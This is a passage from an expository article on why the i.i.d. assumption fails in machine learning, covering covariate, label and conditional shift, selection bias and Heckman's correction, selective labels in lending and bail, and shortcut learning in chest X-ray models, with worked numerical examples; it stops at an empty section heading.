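# Covariate Shift and Selection Bias: Why the I.I.D. Assumption Fails and What Causal Methods Offer

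## The i.i.d. assumption and the ways a distribution can shift

Supervised machine learning fits a prediction rule to past cases with known outcomes, then applies it to new cases whose outcomes are unknown. A spam filter, for example, learns from emails that people have already sorted, and a diagnostic model learns from the records of patients whose illness doctors later confirmed. The theory assumes that new cases come from the same probability distribution as the old ones, but in practice they often do not. This mismatch is called dataset shift, and covariate shift is one well-studied kind. Selection bias, in which the way cases enter a dataset makes it unlike the population, is one cause of dataset shift. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues (2009) suspected in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* that any analysis of real-world data probably has this problem, for reasons ranging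 from biased experimental design to test conditions that nobody could reproduce at training time.

### Loss, risk and the training average

A prediction task has an input X (a patient's age and blood pressure, say) and an outcome Y (whether the patient falls ill). The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination. A rule f turns an input x into a prediction f(x), and a loss function ℓ scores the mistake: 1 for a wrong class and 0 for a right one, for example. The risk of f is its expected loss on a fresh case:

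R(f) = E[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody knows P. What the analyst has is a set of m training cases, and hence an average over them, the empirical risk:

R̂(f) = (1/m) Σ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the rule with the smallest such average. Now write P_S for the source distribution, which produced the training data, and P_T for the target distribution, which the model meets in use. For any fixed rule f,

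E[R̂(f)] = R_S(f), and R_S(f) = R_T(f) is guaranteed only if P_S = P_T.

The average training loss estimates the source risk. It also estimates the target risk if the source and target distributions are the same, but otherwise it does so only by coincidence.

ERM does not fix its rule in advance, of course. It searches for a rule that looks good on the training data, so the winner's average flatters it. Learning theory handles this with bounds that hold for every rule in a class at once. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, give a standard one: with probability at least 1 − δ,

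R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √{ [h(log(2m/h) + 1) + log(4/δ)] / m }

Here h is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the class is. For linear classifiers with ten inputs, h is 11. With 10,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.10, so the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by at most ten percentage points. With a million cases, this limit falls to about 1.2 points.

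The R on the left, however, is the source risk, R_S, so more source data tightens the bound on R_S but doesn't reduce the distance between R_S and the target risk, R_T. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen write that "all bets are off" for problems that violate the i.i.d. assumption. Some theorists instead try to quantify the effect of the violation. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues a line of work that bounds the target error by the source error plus a measure of the distance between the two distributions.

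### Independent, and identically distributed

The i.i.d. assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed. Independence means that, if the distribution is known, knowing one case doesn't help predict another. A dataset of a thousand X-rays from ten patients violates this assumption. Amos Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* gives the example of passive smoking. If one person's smoking affects a neighbour's lungs, their records are not independent.

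Identical distribution means that every case, past and future, comes from the same P. The equation E[R̂(f)] = R_S(f) needs only this assumption, because the expectation of an average is the average of the expectations whether or not the cases are independent. Independence affects how quickly the training average converges as data accumulate, and without it the estimate is usually noisier than it looks. Failures of identical distribution, such as covariate shift and selection bias, make the estimate converge to the wrong number, and collecting more data doesn't correct the error.

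### Three kinds of shift

Any joint distribution factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, uses these factors to sort the ways a distribution can change.

**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Storkey's example is predicting lung cancer five years ahead from present smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke heavily, but not the risk for someone who continues to smoke twenty cigarettes a day.

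**Label shift**, or prior probability shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, suppose spam rises from 30 to 70 percent of all email, but the wording of spam and of legitimate email doesn't change. If a word occurs in 40 percent of spam and 5 percent of legitimate email, then by Bayes' rule the probability that an email containing it is spam rises from 77 to 95 percent.

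**Conditional shift**, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y|X). For example, if flats of a given size on a given street sell for more than they did ten years ago, a model trained on the old sales will underestimate their prices today, even though the inputs have not changed.

The spam example shows that these categories overlap. Label shift usually changes P(Y|X) as well, but Bayes' rule determines that change once the new P(Y) is known. Some authors therefore reserve "concept shift" for cases in which P(X) stays fixed. Usage varies in other ways too. *TAFFY* (2026), a paper on prediction from tabular data, uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y) with the class proportions fixed.

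Covariate shift and label shift dominate the literature, partly because they are convenient. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Tasche, 2022) points out that each fully specifies the target distribution once its one changed factor is known, whereas it is hard to say anything specific about shifts in general. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes the criticism that neither assumption alone is enough for common tasks, and studies a broader class in which a label shift and a covariate shift happen one after the other.

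Storkey sorts shifts by their origin into six types, two of which are covariate shift and prior probability shift. Sample selection bias arises when a case's outcome affects whether it enters the dataset, as when a survey in a railway station misses hurried commuters. Imbalanced data is a deliberate form of this, in which analysts discard cases from a common class to make a rare one easier to learn. Domain shift is a change in measurement, as when inflation changes what a sum of money is worth. Source component shift, which Storkey thinks may be the most common type, is a change in the mix of subpopulations, as when a retailer starts buying the same product from different factories. Storkey ties each type to a causal model because the factorization of the joint distribution is not enough to determine which factor a given event will change.

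### Causal vocabulary

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The direct causes of a variable are its parents. A structural equation computes each variable from its parents and a noise term that stands for everything unmeasured. Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2018), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, discuss the prediction of a disease from risk factors and symptoms across several regions. With smoking as the risk factor and cough as the symptom, the equations are:

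smoking := f₁(region, noise₁)
disease := f₂(smoking, noise₂)
cough := f₃(disease, noise₃)

The sign := marks the direction of causation. An intervention replaces one equation with a value set from outside and leaves the others unchanged. If a government could stop all smoking, the disease rate would fall, through f₂. If it gave everyone an effective cough syrup, the coughing would stop but the disease rate would not change, however well coughing had predicted disease before.

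A causal feature is an input that causes the outcome, like smoking here. An anticausal feature is an effect of the outcome, like the cough. Anticausal prediction is common. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, give the example of recognizing handwritten digits. The writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image, and the classifier infers the intention from the image. They assume the mechanism that turns cause into effect is unrelated to the distribution of the cause. On that assumption, a change in the distribution of inputs in a causal task is a covariate shift, and a change in the frequency of outcomes in an anticausal task is a label shift.

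A confounder is a common cause of two variables. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and Schölkopf and von Kügelgen suggest that economic factors drive both consumer spending and investment in science. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Its causes may be unrelated in general but become related once its value is known. For example, a flat battery and an empty tank occur independently, but if a car will not start, learning that the tank is full makes a flat battery more likely.

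Colliders matter here because the environment can be one of their causes. Suppose one region's clinics record coughs more readily than another's. The recorded cough is then a common effect of region and disease. Among patients with a recorded cough, region and disease are related even after accounting for smoking, so P(Y|X) differs between regions. For this reason, von Kügelgen and colleagues hold that, under covariate shift, when the change comes from outside, the environment cannot directly influence an effect of the outcome.

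### One change, several names

Take the three equations above and give them invented numbers. The disease strikes 20 percent of smokers and 5 percent of non-smokers. Of people with the disease 80 percent cough, and of people without it 20 percent. In region A one person in five smokes, in region B four in five. Nothing else differs. The chance of disease for a coughing patient is then:

| What the model knows | Region A | Region B |
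|---|---|---|
| Cough, smoker | 50% | 50% |
| Cough, non-smoker | 17% | 17% |
| Cough, smoking not recorded | 26% | 45% |

For a model that sees both inputs, the move from A to B is a covariate shift. For a model that sees only the cough, the same move is a label shift, and P(Y|X) has changed. The physical event is identical in both cases. In general, if c is an input that the dataset lacks,

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c) P(c|x)

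The first factor under the sum can hold still everywhere while the second moves with the environment and takes P(y|x) with it.

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) describes a medical case of this kind. A model trained on the general population may learn to predict heart disease from obesity. That relation no longer holds in a rehabilitation centre full of recent smokers, who are often underweight and at high risk. If smoking were the only unmeasured variable that differed between the two populations, then P(y|x, c), with smoking recorded as c, would be the same in both.

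If covariate shift holds for a full set of inputs, it may no longer hold after an analyst drops some of them or compresses them into a coarser summary. Tasche proves that it still holds for every target distribution (excluding targets with inputs that never occur in the source) if and only if the reduced inputs give exactly the same source probabilities for the outcome as the full set did. This condition is strict. In one of Tasche's examples, a single measurement follows a bell curve centred on 0 in the negative class and on 1.5 in the positive class, and positives make up 30 percent of the source. In the target, the measurements centre on 2.5. With the full measurement, the correct share of positives in the target is about 76 percent. If the analyst records only whether the measurement exceeds 0.75 and applies the source rates, the result is about 56 percent.

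Label shift is sturdier. If the distribution of X within each class stays put, so does the distribution of anything computed from X.

In the second chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, the philosopher David Corfield observes that all learning confronts covariate shift if the inputs include the place and time of observation. The flat prices, for example, become a case of covariate shift once the year of sale is an input. This relabelling does not help much, because the training data contain no sales from next year and the model must still extrapolate how prices depend on the date. Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that the covariate shift assumption is untestable without outcomes from the target, so we cannot tell from inputs alone whether a dataset records enough for it to hold.

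Researchers have proposed several competing ways to handle these shifts. One is to make the training data resemble the target by weighting each case by the ratio of target to source density at its input, called the importance weight. Another is to train a single model flexible enough to capture P(Y|X) wherever there are data. A third is to predict from the causes of the outcome, and a related method learns a representation of the inputs whose relation to the outcome is the same in every training environment. Distributionally robust methods minimize the worst-case loss over a range of possible target distributions, while adaptation methods adjust the model using data from the new environment.

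## How selection into a dataset changes what a model learns

A bank finds out whether someone repays a loan only if it makes the loan, and a hospital confirms a disease only in patients doctors decide to test. Let the selection variable S equal 1 if a case enters the dataset with its outcome recorded, and 0 otherwise. A model trained on such data estimates P(y|x, S=1), the probability of the outcome among selected cases with input x, but the bank needs P(y|x), the probability among all applicants with input x.

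### The selection identity

There are two ways to write the probability that a case with input x both has outcome y and enters the dataset:

P(S=1|x) P(y|x, S=1) = P(y|x) P(S=1|x, y)

Dividing by P(S=1|x) gives

P(y|x, S=1) = P(y|x) · P(S=1|x, y) / P(S=1|x)

The fraction on the right measures the distortion. At a given x, it is above 1 for outcomes with a higher-than-average chance of selection and below 1 for those with a lower-than-average chance. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, distinguishes cases by what S depends on.

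Suppose selection depends only on recorded inputs, as when a lender approves loans using a fixed formula based on income and existing debts. Then P(S=1|x, y) = P(S=1|x) and the fraction is 1. This is a covariate shift, because the approved borrowers are richer than applicants overall but default at the same rate at any given x. Statisticians call the absent outcomes "missing at random", a confusing name because the lender's formula need not involve any chance.

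If selection depends only on the outcome, P(X|Y) stays the same and the result is a label shift. P(y|x) does change, but in a simple way. For a yes-or-no outcome, dividing the identity for y = 1 by the identity for y = 0 gives

odds(y=1|x, S=1) = odds(y=1|x) · P(S=1|y=1) / P(S=1|y=0)

so selection multiplies the odds by the same number at every x. Take a case-control study, which recruits people with a disease and a smaller share of healthy people for comparison. If it recruits every patient and one healthy person in ten, the odds rise tenfold. Someone with a true risk of 2 percent appears to have a risk of 17 percent, and someone with a true risk of 10 percent appears to have one of 53 percent. The ratio between the two people's odds is still 5.4, and an analyst who knows how common the disease is in the population can undo the rest.

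In the remaining case, selection depends on inputs and outcome together, or on unrecorded variables related to the outcome. The fraction of examples selected then generally varies with both x and y, which produces a conditional shift. Statisticians call the outcomes of the unselected examples "missing not at random". According to Zadrozny, a model cannot learn P(y|x) here without data on the variables that control selection, for both selected and unselected examples.

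Researchers also use the term "sample selection bias" inconsistently. Storkey uses it only when the outcome affects selection, whereas Zadrozny mostly uses it for selection that depends only on the inputs.

### A loan example

Consider 1,000 loan applicants in one income band. Half have good references, which the loan officers read but nobody enters in the database.

| | Applicants | Would default | Approved | Approved and default |
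|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good references | 500 | 50 (10%) | 450 (90%) | 45 |
| Other applicants | 500 | 200 (40%) | 150 (30%) | 60 |
| Whole band | 1,000 | 250 (25%) | 600 (60%) | 105 (17.5%) |

A model that uses only income learns a default rate of 17.5 percent for this band, while the true rate is 25 percent. The officers approve 105 of the 250 people who would default, or 42 percent, and 60 percent of applicants overall, so the identity gives the same answer, 25% × 0.42 / 0.60 = 17.5%. Selection depended on the outcome among people with the same income because the officers, who could not see the outcome, saw something that predicts it. If the bank relied on the model and approved everyone in the band, 36 percent of the 400 applicants it used to reject would default.

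Reweighting the approved loans by income does not help. All 600 borrowers have the same income, so they all get the same importance weight, and the weighted default rate is still 17.5 percent. If the database had included references, the model would have learned the correct rates of 10 and 40 percent for the two groups.

Real lenders produce this situation in several ways. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, mention staff who overrule a credit score because of a court judgment that is not among the model's inputs. A lender may also have based past decisions on an input that new privacy rules now forbid.

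### Selection can create a relation

In the loan example, selection changed the level of a risk. It can also make two unrelated traits look related. Suppose that musical and athletic talent are independent, and that one person in five has each talent. Of 100 people, 4 have both talents, 16 have only musical talent, 16 have only athletic talent and 64 have neither. An academy admits everyone who has at least one of them. Of its 20 musicians, 4 are athletes, or 20 percent, the same as in the population. Its other 16 students are all athletes, because the academy doesn't admit anyone with neither talent. A model trained on the academy's records would predict athletic talent with certainty for anyone who isn't musical, but in the whole population four in five such people have no athletic talent.

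Admission here is a collider, and the dataset conditions on it by including only people who were admitted. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, stress that randomized experiments remove confounding but not selection bias. They give the example of a training programme whose higher-earning participants report their incomes more often. Even if people had been assigned to the programme at random, the reported incomes would still overstate what participants earn on average.

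Selection can also bias what a model learns when the outcome doesn't affect who enters the data, but a cause of a recorded input does. Bareinboim and colleagues give a graph of this kind, which a survey about exercise and heart disease can illustrate. People with more free time exercise more and answer surveys more often. People with a robust constitution also exercise more, and they have healthier hearts. Among people who exercise a lot, those with little free time are more likely to be robust, because free time is less likely to explain their exercise, and they are less likely to answer. The survey therefore overstates heart disease in this group, even though free time affects the heart only through exercise.

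### When selected data are enough

Bareinboim and colleagues found a general test for such cases, which uses a causal graph that includes S as a node. They call P(y|x) recoverable if the graph and the selected data together determine it, meaning that any two models that fit the graph and produce the same selected data also have the same P(y|x). They proved that P(y|x) is recoverable if and only if the graph implies that Y and S are independent given X.

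The "if" half follows from the selection identity, because the fraction equals 1 when the independence holds. For the "only if" half, they show that whenever the independence fails, two models exist that fit the same selected data but disagree about the population. For example, suppose 75 percent of the people who answer a survey question say yes. It may be that 75 percent of the population would say yes and opinion has no effect on who answers. It may also be that only 50 percent would say yes, but those people are three times as likely to answer as everyone else. Both cases produce the same responses, so no estimation technique or sample size can tell them apart.

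Data from outside the selected sample can sometimes rescue the estimate. Suppose there are further variables C such that Y and S are independent given X and C together. If the selected data include C, and if its distribution in the whole population at each x is available from another source, then

P(y|x) = Σ_c P(y|x, c, S=1) P(c|x)

In the loan example, C is the quality of the references. The approved loans supply the default rates of 10 and 40 percent, and the full set of applications supplies the equal shares. Weighting the rates by these shares gives 25 percent. The bank also needs references for rejected applicants, but not their outcomes. *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) builds on the same definition and derives assumptions under which a causal effect can be recovered from data affected by both selection and confounding.

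### Heckman's correction

The theorem establishes what a graph can guarantee without assumptions about the shape of the relations between variables. The economist James Heckman had earlier shown how much such assumptions can add. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman, 1979) treats selection bias as the result of leaving a variable out of a regression, and applies the idea to women's labour supply. A survey records wages only for women who work, and a woman who could earn little is less likely to work.

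The model has an equation for the wage a woman could earn, Y*, and another for whether she works:

Y* = α + Xβ + V
S = 1 if Zγ + ε ≥ 0

X and Z are recorded variables, and V and ε stand for everything unmeasured. If some unmeasured quality, such as ambition, raises both the wage and the chance of working, V and ε are correlated. The average of V among working women is then not zero. If V and ε are jointly normal, and ε has variance 1, the expected wage of a working woman is

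E[Y|x, z, S=1] = α + xβ + σ · φ(zγ)/Φ(zγ)

where σ is the covariance of V and ε, and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. The ratio φ/Φ is large for people who were unlikely to be selected. It is 0.20 for a woman with a 90 percent chance of working, 0.80 at 50 percent and 1.75 at 10 percent. An ordinary regression omits this term and credits its effect to whichever inputs vary with it.

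Heckman's correction has two steps. The analyst first estimates γ by fitting a probit model (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes based on the normal distribution) to data on all women, working or not, and uses this estimate to compute the ratio for each working woman. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of wages on X and the ratio.

The method assumes that both equations are linear in their inputs and that the unmeasured terms are jointly normal and independent of the recorded variables. In practice it also needs an excluded variable, which affects whether a woman works but not what she could earn. Without one, the ratio depends on the same inputs as the wage and is close to a straight line over much of its range, so the second regression can hardly separate the ratio's effect from the effects of those inputs. Kim and Lee (2025) note in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection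 models with no excluded variable* that the estimates can then be poor and that a suitable variable is often impossible to find.

Kim and Lee's alternative assumes that the selection bias depends only on a person's probability of selection. Two people with different inputs but equal probabilities then have the same bias, so it cancels when we compare them. This method needs neither normality nor an excluded variable, but for the comparisons to determine β, the outcome equation must be linear, at least one input must be continuous, and the selection probability must not be a function of a single weighted sum of the inputs. Some restriction of this kind is unavoidable. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) applies the graphical condition to the model of female labour supply and concludes that nothing can control for the selection without assumptions about functional form.

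Kozodoi and colleagues tested the predictions of Heckman's method on simulated and real loans. In the simulations, it did badly when every decision was based on a credit score computed from recorded data. It beat their own method, which infers outcomes for some of the rejected applicants, only when a hidden variable had overridden more than 20 percent of the decisions. On real loans, they measured the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer. This was 0.798 for a model that ignored rejected applicants, 0.803 for a two-step Heckman model, and 0.744 for a bivariate probit, a related model for yes-or-no outcomes. The correction can therefore help when hidden factors strongly affect selection, but it may make a bank's model worse when they don't.

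### Selective labels

In lending and similar fields, the decision that a model is supposed to improve often determines which outcomes are missing from the data. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this situation in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their main example is bail, where a defendant's failure to return to court can be observed only if the judge releases the defendant, and the judge may act on information that no record contains.

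D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem as a student consultant to a microlender. Repayment data existed only for loans the officers had made, so the model's advice was easy to check when it was stricter than the officers, but impossible to check when it would have approved someone they had rejected. Those rejected applicants matter most to a lender that wants to expand access to credit.

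Complete records may not solve the problem either. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection bias often fail even if the decision-makers used no hidden information, because some kinds of case never get a label. For those cases P(S=1|x) is zero, and the right-hand side of the selection identity becomes zero divided by zero. In one of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, no approved applicant had a value between −3 and 1 on a certain input, though the most common value among all applicants lay in that range. Weighting cannot correct for this, because the approved sample has no cases in that range to weight.

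Lakkaraju and colleagues use the differences in leniency between judges. Their method, contraction, starts from the most lenient judge. Suppose this judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a stricter colleague releases 70 of 100. The analyst takes the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, removes the 20 whom the model rates as riskiest, counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to return to court, and compares this with the stricter judge's count. The comparison is fair if cases are assigned to judges at random. In this example, the method provides little information about release rates above 90 percent.

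Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, study when differences between decision-makers reveal P(y|x) exactly. In the loan example, suppose applicants in the income band are randomly assigned to one of two officers. The strict officer behaves as before, so per 1,000 applicants there are 600 loans and 105 defaults. The lenient officer approves ten percentage points more of each group, which makes 700 loans and 130 defaults. The extra 100 loans bring 25 extra defaults, a rate of 25 percent, which is the true rate for the band.

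That worked because the extra leniency was equal for both groups. If the second officer instead approves everyone with good references and 60 percent of the rest, 170 of the 800 loans default. The extra 200 loans bring 65 extra defaults, so the estimate is 32.5 percent. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is correct exactly when the difference in leniency is unrelated to hidden risk among people with the same recorded inputs. They consider this condition too strong for most uses and derive bounds for when it fails. In the last example, the 200 applicants whom the lenient officer rejects might all repay or all default, so the band's default rate lies between 17 and 37 percent. Assuming a limit on how strongly hidden factors influence selection would narrow the range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also obtains only a range when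 judges see more than the algorithm does.

Some comparisons avoid the problem. D'Amour discusses a framework by Ben-Michael and colleagues for trials that randomly give AI assistance to some human decision-makers but not others. Nobody can count the good borrowers either group rejected, but randomization makes the total number of good borrowers about the same in both groups. The difference in good borrowers rejected therefore follows from the difference in good borrowers approved, which the bank can observe.

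### Which assumptions data can test

The most important assumption, that Y and S are independent given X, is almost never testable with the selected data. Testing it would require the outcomes of unselected cases, which are missing. The bank's record of 105 defaults in 600 loans would fit equally well if the band's true default rate were 17.5 percent and officers ignored references. Bareinboim and colleagues mention situations in which observational data do reveal selection bias, but they are rare.

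In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) estimate how a model will perform in a new population when selection affects the source labels. They point out that the data can partly test another requirement, positivity, which is the assumption that every kind of case has some chance of selection. A bank knows the inputs of all its applicants, so it can look for types of applicant it has never approved. With many inputs the check is less conclusive, because most exact combinations occur once or not at all.

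The other methods also combine testable and untestable assumptions. For Heckman's correction, the data can show whether an excluded variable predicts selection but not, in general, whether it is irrelevant to the outcome. Kim and Lee's nonlinearity condition is easy to check because it concerns only the probability of selection. An analyst who relies on differences between judges can check whether their release rates differ and whether their defendants have similar recorded characteristics, as random assignment implies. The analyst cannot check whether the extra defendants whom a lenient judge releases have typical hidden risks.

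The direct way to test for selection bias is to collect some outcomes without selection. Kozodoi and colleagues could do this because the lender Monedo had approved a number of loans at random. When they evaluated models on ordinary approved loans, their estimates of the ranking measure described above differed by about 0.12 from the value on the random sample. Reweighting the evaluation data left the error at about 0.13. Their method, which keeps rejected applicants in the evaluation and draws their missing outcomes from prior estimates of risk, reduced the error to 0.01. Random approvals cost money because some of these borrowers default, and a court could hardly release defendants at random to collect outcomes.

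### Which learners are affected

A learning algorithm may fail to recover P(y|x) even if selection depends only on recorded inputs and so leaves P(y|x) unchanged in the selected data. Zadrozny calls a learner "local" if, with unlimited data, its output depends only on P(y|x), and "global" if it also depends on P(x). Selection on inputs changes P(x), so it affects only global learners. Zadrozny classes logistic regression as local because it models P(y|x) directly. The global learners include naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class, decision trees, and soft-margin support vector machines, which tolerate some misclassified training cases.

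Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records, by making people under 30 nine times as likely to enter the training data as people over 30. As the biased training set grew, the bias hurt logistic regression less, but the harm to the support vector machine did not shrink, and naive Bayes made more errors. Decision trees unexpectedly did very well. Zadrozny suggested that selection distorts how the tree splits the data but not the class frequencies in its final branches.

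Fan, Davidson and colleagues, including Zadrozny, revised the classification in a follow-up, *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*. They argue that no algorithm is local or global in itself. A learner is immune to selection on inputs if the models it can choose from include the true P(y|x), and otherwise selection can affect it. Logistic regression had looked immune in Zadrozny's simulated example partly because a logistic function had generated the data. If the true relation has another shape, logistic regression can only approximate it, and it fits best where the selected data are densest. Fan and colleagues add that in realistic problems, where the true function is unknown, there is no complete way to check whether the learner's models include it.

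## How standard learners fail when the data change

Developers usually check a model by training it on a random part of their data and measuring its error on the rest. Both parts come from the source distribution, so the held-out error estimates the source risk R_S, and the target risk R_T may be much higher. Standard learners fail in three main ways when the data change, even when the held-out error is low. A restricted model may make large errors where training data are sparse. A flexible model may rely on an association that exists only in the source data. Finally, many models may have equal held-out accuracy but behave differently in a new environment, and which one training produces is arbitrary.

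### A harder population or a broken relation

When a model does worse in a new environment, the cases there may be harder, or the relation it learned may no longer hold. Let r_S(x) and r_T(x) be the expected loss of a fixed rule f at input x in the source and in the target. Then

R_T(f) − R_S(f) = Σ_x [P_T(x) − P_S(x)] r_S(x) + Σ_x P_T(x) [r_T(x) − r_S(x)]

The first sum is the change in loss due to a different mix of inputs. It is positive if inputs on which the rule already did badly become more common. Ulichney and Coston warn that an average over held-out data can hide poor performance on such inputs. The second sum is the change in loss due to a different relation between inputs and outcomes. It is zero under covariate shift, because the loss at a given x changes only if P(Y|x) does.

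Suppose a classifier misreads 5 percent of clear scans and 25 percent of blurred ones. At the hospital that supplied the training data, 80 percent of scans are clear, so the error rate is 9 percent. At a second hospital, only 40 percent are clear, and the error rate is 17 percent. A third hospital has the original mix, but the disease no longer comes with a sign that the classifier relies on. The classifier now misreads 15 percent of clear scans and still 25 percent of blurred ones, so the error rate is again 17 percent. To tell these two cases apart, an analyst needs outcomes from the new hospital and has to compare its error rates with those at the original hospital on scans of the same kind. This comparison is impossible for inputs that never occur in the source, such as images from a new type of camera, because r_S is unknown for them.

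### Restricted models in sparse regions

Like logistic regression on selected data, any model too simple for the true P(y|x) fits best where the training data are densest, and its errors elsewhere can be large. Electricity demand is an example, because people use more power on both cold and hot days. Suppose a utility in a warm region fits a straight line to demand by least squares, with these invented numbers:

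| Temperature | Share of training days | True demand | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 2% | 130 | 80 |
| 18 °C | 49% | 100 | 104 |
| 28 °C | 49% | 130 | 128 |

The line's average error in the warm region is 4 units, and a random held-out set from that region would give about the same figure, since only 2 percent of its days are cold. In a region where half the days are at 8 °C and half at 18 °C, the average error is 27 units. Demand at each temperature is the same in both regions, so this is a pure covariate shift and the whole increase comes from the first sum. More data from the warm region would not help, because the best line for that region would not change. A curve would fit all three temperatures. This kind of misspecification, where a straight line is fitted to a curved relationship, is the main reason to reweight training data.

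### Associations that hold only in the training data

Empirical risk minimization favours any input that lowers the average training loss, regardless of why that input is associated with the outcome. Images contain many traces of how they entered a dataset, and a flexible model can use these traces to predict the outcome.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai, and tested them on a third, in Indiana. They used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the networks ranked cases by risk; guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both systems scored 0.931 on held-out images from those systems and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

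The hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia for 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 percent of the NIH images, so Mount Sinai supplied 91 percent of the pneumonia cases but 20 percent of the other images. A rule that ignores the image and ranks every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scores 0.861 on the pooled test data. A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from these two systems. It could do this without the metal markers that technicians use to show the patient's left or right side, which differ between hospitals. In a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in an image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty.

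Selection created much of this association. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai images were also labeled positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

The network's score fell from 0.931 on held-out images to 0.815 in Indiana, but the same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Its Indiana score was therefore about what it achieved when identifying the hospital could not help it predict, and was higher than the Indiana scores of networks trained on only one system (0.725 and 0.756). The shortcut had inflated the held-out score, but this comparison does not establish that it made predictions in Indiana worse.

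To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues also drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each system. Overall, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, but the rates differed between the two halves.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on held-out data | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
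| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

All five networks were tested on the same Indiana images, so a harder population cannot explain the differences in the last column. As the gap between the two rates widened, the held-out score rose and the Indiana score fell. The fall is uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for the last column overlap.

The problem also arises with data from a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department had scanners from different manufacturers, and a network identified which department each portable scan came from without error. Pneumonia rates in the two groups were 41 and 33 percent.

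The first COVID-19 datasets contained an even stronger shortcut. Many developers took positive images from one collection and negative images from another, so any difference between the collections separated the classes perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained some networks on data of this kind and others on a dataset from a single Spanish region. In both cases, the AUC was about 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset but only 0.70 to 0.76 on images from the other.

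Part of this drop could have come from harder cases in the second dataset. Many positive images in the first dataset came from scientific publications, which tend to show visible disease, while those in the second came from patients with positive laboratory tests, some of whom may have had normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the evaluation, counting a patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap persisted. Simpler models, including logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, did no better.

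They also edited the images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers of a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to almost 50 percent. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised it more.

A network may use such a marker simply because the lungs alone do not determine the diagnosis in every case and the marker adds information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that models can rely on an unreliable feature even when a reliable one completely determines the outcome. In a simple version of their setting, the outcome y is +1 or −1 and the reliable feature x₁ equals y. The unreliable feature x₂ equals 2y in 90 percent of training cases and −2y in the rest. A linear classifier predicts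 the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in small steps that reduce the loss. If both weights start at zero, the first step raises each in proportion to the average of y times its feature, which is 1 for x₁ and 1.6 for x₂. In units of the step size, the unreliable feature then contributes 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 to the score and the reliable one contributes 1, so the classifier gets every exception wrong. With more training, w₁ keeps growing until the reliable feature outweighs the unreliable one, while w₂ levels off above zero. How much the final model relies on x₂ therefore depends partly on when training stops. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew. They also identify a geometric skew. A classifier with many inputs can separate most cases by the unreliable feature and fit the few exceptions individually, which takes smaller weights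 than fitting every case through the reliable features.

### Equally accurate models that behave differently

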